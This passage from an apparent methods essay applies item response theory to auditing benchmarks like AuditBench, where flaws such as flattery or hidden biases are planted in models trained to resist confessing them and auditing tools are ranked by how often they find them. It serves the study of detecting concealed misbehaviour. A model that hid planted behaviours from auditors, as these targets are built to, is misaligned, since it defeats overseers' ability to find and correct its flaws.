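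An evaluation reported as repeated may not have produced new judgments. In Anand's own experiment, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first exact copies of earlier ones, because the service that passed requests to the judges had stored their replies. This made the judges appear perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the error from the identification codes attached to the replies.

Papers on auditing tools would need to report more, including the investigator, the grader, the recipes and which target models share a flaw. The most useful addition would be a file with the outcome of every run. Other researchers could then estimate the variance components and combine the results with those from other investigators and newly planted flaws.

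## Measuring the difficulty of a planted flaw, and choosing flaws by it

A flaw that every tool finds or every tool misses does not help rank the tools. The sample-size calculations treated all flaws equally, so they show how many flaws a benchmark needs but not which ones. Item response theory (IRT) could help a laboratory choose. Many large examinations use it to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from one table of right and wrong answers. In an auditing benchmark, the tools would be the candidates and the target models would be the questions.

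Nobody has published an IRT analysis of auditing tools. The IRT results below come from other AI benchmarks or from simulations, and the figures for auditing tools are calculations from stated assumptions.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model, gives each tool an ability θ and each target model a difficulty b. The chance that an investigator with the tool finds the flaw in one run is

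P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A tool's ability and a flaw's difficulty are measured on the same scale, in logits. A tool finds a flaw 50% of the time when its ability equals the flaw's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one logit higher, and 27% of the time when its ability is one logit lower.

This model assumes that every flaw separates strong tools from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops the assumption by giving each target model a discrimination a as well:

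P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

At a discrimination of 1.5, a tool whose ability is one unit above the flaw's difficulty succeeds 82% of the time, and a tool one unit below it succeeds 18% of the time. At a discrimination of 0.5, the rates are 62% and 38%, so the flaw is much less useful for telling the two tools apart.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer model with four parameters, in which a test-taker's chance of success never falls below a guessing rate or rises above a ceiling. A guessing rate might suit AuditBench, where one of the investigator's ten guesses may be right by chance.

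If every tool makes the same number of runs on every target model, the one-parameter model ranks the tools exactly by success rate. *CWE-bench* (2026) reports such a fit for 11 AI agents that each attempted 250 security tasks four times. The fitted abilities followed the order of the success rates, and the fit added a common scale for agents and tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the four agents in the top tier, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lowest. The intervals for the top four overlapped, so the fit gives no clear order among them.

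The two-parameter model can change the order of the tools because it ranks them by a weighted success rate, in which each flaw counts in proportion to its discrimination. This follows from the equations in Takayama and Shimizu (2026), *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. For this reason, Jo and Wilson (2025) warn in *Position*, a paper on what benchmark scores measure, that ability in IRT is different from accuracy. Two systems with equal accuracy can receive different abilities if they fail on different questions.

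IRT helps more when some results are missing. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated sets of 8 to 12 systems facing 6 to 8 conditions, which is close to the size of an auditing benchmark. When every system faced every condition, simple averages recovered the true ranking perfectly. When systems faced only about two thirds of the conditions, and some weak systems faced only easy ones, the correlation between the ranking from simple averages and the true ranking fell as low as 0.81. The ranking from the two-parameter model still had a correlation of 0.996 or higher. Kang generated the data from the two-parameter model, with at least 200 trials for each combination, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

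AuditBench's own table of results is complete, but later papers have tested new tools on only part of the benchmark. Herbster and colleagues, for example, used only the 28 easier target models. IRT could in principle correct for the easier models and put their steering method on the same scale as the original tools, if one scale fits them all.

### How much a flaw reveals about a tool

A result is most informative when the flaw's difficulty is close to the tool's ability. Statisticians express this as Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

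information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The information from different flaws adds up, and the standard error of the tool's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table assumes a discrimination of 1.5 and one run per flaw.

| Chance that the tool finds each flaw | Information per flaw | Standard error with 14 flaws | Flaws needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
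| 50% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 14 |
| 70% | 0.47 | 0.39 | about 17 |
| 85% | 0.29 | 0.50 | about 27 |
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.82 | about 74 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1.79 | about 350 |

The table is the same for hard flaws, since a 5% chance of success gives as little information as a 95% chance. Difficulty doesn't have to be exactly right, because a designer who aims for a 50% chance of success and ends up at 70% loses only the equivalent of two or three flaws.

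Easy flaws separate tools poorly because scores bunch together near the top, even though each score has a smaller standard error. With 14 flaws that a tool finds 95% of the time, its success rate has a standard error of 6 points, compared with 13 points for 14 flaws that it finds half the time. But a rival that is better by half a unit of ability would score 97.6% instead of 95% on the easy flaws, and 68% instead of 50% on the flaws that the first tool finds half the time.

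Discrimination matters even more, because the formula squares it. At its most informative point, a flaw with a discrimination of 1.5 gives nine times as much information as one with a discrimination of 0.5. Lucky guesses reduce the information. According to the formula that Zhou and colleagues use, if even the weakest tool would succeed 20% of the time, a flaw with a discrimination of 1.5 gives a third less information about a tool whose ability matches the flaw's difficulty.

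The model ignores any tendency of a tool to suit some flaws and not others, so the formula is far too optimistic in implying that 64 runs per flaw would cut the standard error in the first row from 0.36 to less than 0.05.

### Thirteen tools as test-takers

A laboratory has to measure the difficulty of flaws before it can choose them by difficulty, and AuditBench has only 13 configurations to measure it with. Suppose that all 13 have abilities close to a flaw's difficulty, that the discrimination is 1, and that each configuration makes one run. Each result then adds 0.25 to the Fisher information about the difficulty, for a total of 3.25. The standard error is therefore 0.55 logits, and the 95% interval extends about 1.1 logits to either side of the estimate. A configuration that seems to have an even chance of finding the flaw might actually find it anywhere from 25% to 75% of the time.

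Even this is a best case, because it assumes that the tools' abilities are known and that none is far from the flaw's difficulty. A laboratory would need about 60 test-takers to narrow the interval to half a logit either side, and about 250 to narrow it to a quarter of a logit.

Discrimination is even harder to estimate. If the 13 abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the flaw's true discrimination is 1, the 95% interval runs from below zero to about 2.4, so the laboratory could not tell whether the flaw separates tools very sharply or not at all.

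AuditBench has 208 runs on each target model, but they come from only 13 tool configurations, each run 16 times. As Takayama and Shimizu point out, asking the same model again may reduce the noise in its answers without creating another independent respondent. With the invented variance components from the generalizability example, 13 tools would leave an uncertainty of about half a logit in either direction, however many runs each made. The remaining error comes from the quirks of those 13 tools, some of which are close variants of each other, and only adding other tools can average it out.

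Benchmarks for language models can estimate difficulty much more reliably. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 questions twice, using a different group of 500 models each time, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. It also notes that the 1,000 models came from just 50 combinations of base family and size, so they were less varied than their number suggests. If the difficulties of planted flaws had a standard deviation of 1 logit, estimates from two different groups of 13 tools, with one run each, would have a correlation of at most 0.76.

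Simulations confirm that estimates are less reliable when there are few test-takers. Takayama and Shimizu varied the number of test-takers from 25 to 1,000 and found that, from 100 upwards, the error in difficulty and discrimination was inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks and compared four fitting methods. The methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Both problems may apply to AuditBench, which has few configurations and whose published success rates fall into clusters.

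Difficulty estimates can be wrong even when the ranking of models is stable. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 questions from the answers of just 12 models. They split the questions into two sets, and their method ranked the 12 models identically on both, which is unsurprising with thousands of questions in each set and a deliberate mix of strong and weak models. They also re-estimated the parameters from random subsets of the questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the original estimates. Both checks used the same 12 models, so they don't show how a question's difficulty would change if 12 other models had answered it.

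### What 192 models could support

The study closest in subject to auditing is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026). They collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions, and fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, and truthfulness.

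One aim was to shorten the benchmarks through adaptive testing. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the test-taker's ability, asks the most informative question for that estimate, updates the estimate, and repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used three quarters of the models to choose questions and tried the short tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and cut the number of questions by 97% to 99%.

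Most of that saving comes from asking fewer questions, regardless of how they are chosen. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, an 18% to 34% reduction in error means ten chosen questions are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer. With 25 questions the reduction was 4% to 21%, and with 50 questions random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

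An auditing laboratory has less to gain from adaptive testing. The three benchmarks had between 296 and 1,318 questions to choose from, whereas AuditBench has 14 flaws, so an adaptive test that used ten of them would leave out only four. The laboratory would save some runs but would still have to plant all 14 flaws. The short tests also predict only a score on the same benchmark, not success on new flaws.

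The same study shows that a designer can easily pick the wrong questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured their discrimination in the other. The questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Each half had up to 96 models, several times as many test-takers as AuditBench has.

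The cause is partly mathematical. If a question happens to divide the models perfectly, so that every model above some ability passes and every model below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. A perfect split is far more likely to occur by chance with 13 tools than with 96 models. If a laboratory selected flaws from AuditBench for their high discrimination, most of that discrimination would probably be due to luck.

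A laboratory with so few tools should probably use the one-parameter model, though it may not be correct. On all eight benchmarks, a standard test rejected its assumption that all questions discriminate equally. Under a criterion that penalizes extra parameters more heavily, the one-parameter model scored better on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty and use the two-parameter model. With 13 tools, however, estimates of discrimination are so noisy that using them to weight flaws could easily do more harm than weighting all flaws equally.

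### Priors, predicted difficulty and pilot runs

The usual remedy for a shortage of test-takers is a prior, a starting assumption that pulls extreme estimates back towards plausible values. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors, the top 25 questions kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. But a prior adds little information about any particular flaw. With 13 tools and a prior standard deviation of 1 logit for difficulty, the 95% interval for a flaw's difficulty would narrow from ±1.1 logits to about ±0.95, and the estimate would move almost a quarter of the way towards the average.

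*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fits a two-parameter model to data from many questions and few LLMs. It likewise reports that priors make the estimates much more stable but don't quite remove the underlying imbalance. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a prior that deliberately pulls a model's estimated ability towards the average early in an adaptive test, when there are few answers. Estimates for an auditing tool tested on only a few flaws need the same caution, because such a prior would make a very good tool look closer to average than it is.

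Another option is to predict difficulty from what a laboratory knows about a target model before running any tool on it, such as its training recipe. In AuditBench, the gap in average success between the easiest and hardest recipes is roughly 1.3 logits. Sheshadri and colleagues also measured how often each target model showed its flaw and how often it confessed in response to other prompts designed to make it confess. The investigator could reliably find flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by ordinary questioning, because the target models showed them in ordinary replies. The medical biases that Wang and colleagues planted were likewise easier to find when the models' reasoning revealed them.

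How openly a flaw shows does not fully determine its difficulty. One AuditBench flaw makes the target model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery and missed the flaw. Fourteen flaws are also too few to show which features affect difficulty. Three features unrelated to difficulty would, on average, appear to explain 23% of its variation among 14 flaws, and six would appear to explain 46%. The effect of the recipe is easier to study because AuditBench plants every flaw with each of its four recipes.

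Pilot runs with several investigators could supply more test-takers. Pairing 13 tools with four AI agents as investigators would give 52 combinations. If these were independent, the interval for a flaw's difficulty would narrow from ±1.1 logits to a little over ±0.5, but they wouldn't be, because each tool would appear four times and each investigator 13 times. This still seems the most promising remedy, because the same runs would also measure how much the ranking of tools depends on the investigator.

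The investigators should differ in ability and in the questions they ask. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) used language models in place of human exam candidates to estimate how hard the questions were for people. Plain simulated candidates gave poor estimates, while candidates built with diagnostic profiles gave much better ones. Results from equally capable auditing agents that ask similar questions would probably reveal little about how hard a flaw is for a different kind of auditor. Weak investigators are also useful in a pilot. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included weaker models because strong ones alone might have solved most questions and hidden the differences between them.

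A finer score would also help. Takayama and Shimizu compared yes-or-no answers with the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. In their simulations, which started with 100 test-takers giving yes-or-no answers, adding 50 with probability scores improved the question estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with yes-or-no answers. AuditBench already uses something similar, a success rate over 16 runs, which is much less noisy than a single result. The quirks of individual tools are therefore probably the larger problem.

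### When tools find different flaws

All these remedies assume that one number can describe a tool's ability. If discrimination is positive, both the one-parameter and the two-parameter model predict that the better of two tools is more likely to succeed on every flaw. AuditBench's published counts contradict this. Compared with no tool, Petri's transcripts raised the odds of finding deference to users by 1.6 logits and lowered the odds of finding concern for animal welfare by 2.4 logits. Each difference is about four standard errors when calculated from the runs alone, so chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain either one.

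That pair of flaws is an extreme example, and other tools might fit a common scale better. A single scale might also be a useful summary even if it is not strictly correct. But if tools differ mainly in which flaws they find, an overall ability score hides what an auditor most needs to know.

Safety benchmarks have the same problem. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three factors explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The scores therefore partly cancelled out in a plain average of two refusal benchmarks and OR-Bench-Hard. The ranking from an adaptive test of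 25 questions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking on that average. The correlation rose to 0.96 after the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks measured the same tendency.

Multidimensional IRT gives each test-taker several abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that one ability can sometimes compensate for another, as when someone recognizes a friend by voice in poor light. An auditor might find a flaw either by questioning the target model or by reading its internal activity. Other cases require every skill. The investigator that mistook growing enthusiasm for flattery had good evidence but misinterpreted it, so a better tool might not have helped.

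Jo and Wilson describe models for both situations, in which each question requires certain skills and each test-taker either has a skill or lacks it. These models might suit auditing better than a single scale. But a laboratory would have to decide which skills each flaw requires, and with 14 flaws, only a few would test each skill.

A simpler check uses person-fit statistics, which flag a test-taker who fails easy questions but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to detect models that they had instructed to be unusually cautious on only some questions. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, it caught at least 80% of these cases. The same statistic could flag a tool like Petri, whose overall success rate is misleading. It would be less sensitive with 14 flaws, since the study used at least 100 questions per model.

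### Flaws chosen to separate today's tools

Even with accurate difficulties, it is unclear whether a laboratory should choose flaws by them. The strongest case for doing so comes from benchmarks of AI agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. Across seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the ranking of new agents better than random subsets of the same size did. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four such tasks out of 65, too few for the method to work.

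Agent benchmarks save money this way because their tasks already exist and are expensive to run. With planted flaws, most of the money is spent before the first run. If a laboratory kept flaws at the same rate as Ndzomga kept tasks, it would have to plant between 25 and 47 to end up with 14 of medium difficulty, or more than 200 at SciCode's rate. Since it would already have paid for the extra flaws, it might as well use them all.

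The choice of flaws can also decide which tool ranks first. In the invented table of three tools and five flaws, tool A did best on every flaw except the coding one, where it did worst. The coding flaw would therefore have a low or even negative discrimination when estimated from these results. A designer who selected flaws by discrimination would drop it, and tool A would then overtake tool B.

Automatic checks for bad questions could have the same effect. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) presents a check for questions that test-takers who do well on the other questions are no more likely to get right. The check works with relatively few test-takers and is good at finding wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording. In an auditing benchmark, it could reveal a grading error or a target model that doesn't show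 its flaw. But it would also flag the coding flaw, on which tool B is truly better, so a person should look at each flagged flaw before anyone removes it.

The 30% to 70% rule is safer because it doesn't depend on discrimination, but it can still remove flaws that matter. The average success rate on contextual optimism, an AuditBench flaw, is probably below 30%, so the rule would remove it. Yet few flaws give a stronger reason to use one tool over another, because scaffolded user sampling revealed this one and no interpretability tool did.

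A filter based on existing tools favours whatever those tools have in common. Prompting techniques make up six of AuditBench's 13 configurations, so they strongly influence which flaws count as medium. The filter also removes flaws that all of today's tools miss, even if a new interpretability tool could find them. Ndzomga found signs of this problem among AI agents. An elaborate method that picked the tasks most useful for predicting earlier agents' scores did worse than the simple filter when the new agents ran on different software.

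In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU results, such a filter might have discarded 225 of the 470 questions in three mathematics subjects, because their estimated discrimination was zero. These questions were mostly too hard to separate the models in the data, nearly all of which came from an archived leaderboard. Removing them would have made the benchmark better at ranking those models but less useful for later models that are good at mathematics.

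Choosing only the most informative questions causes another problem. According to *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), it tends to select coding tasks that are too hard and too similar to one another, which makes the full score harder to predict. Its method is to choose informative tasks separately within each band of difficulty, using records of how earlier agents approached each task as well as whether they succeeded. An auditing laboratory could use its transcripts in the same way, for example by noting whether an investigator ever saw good evidence of the flaw.

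A benchmark of medium-difficulty flaws also can't show how often a tool would find real ones. If the designer picks flaws that tools find about half the time, a success rate near 50% reflects that choice. Ndzomga found that reduced benchmarks predicted agents' rankings much better than they predicted agents' scores, especially for agents unlike the earlier ones. Questions on which systems' success rates differ, as in one of Anand's sets, aren't necessarily typical of real use. The gap between benchmark and real use may be wider for auditing, because nobody knows how hard naturally occurring flaws are to find.

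A laboratory can avoid much of this by choosing behaviours for their relevance and adjusting their difficulty afterwards, which exam writers can't easily do with a finished question. It could train the target model more or less against confessing, make the flaw appear in more or fewer situations, or partly merge the model back into the original. The adjustment should affect all tools about equally. Switching from transcripts to documents, for example, would make most flaws easier to find, but it would help scaffolded text completion much more than other tools.

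An auditing benchmark needs a few flaws that are too hard for any current tool so that it can measure the next generation of tools, even though these flaws add almost nothing to a ranking of today's. On the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues studied, the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0, so the questions did little to distinguish those models. *CWE-bench* has more room for improvement, since about 66 of its 250 tasks have a difficulty above the ability of its strongest agent.
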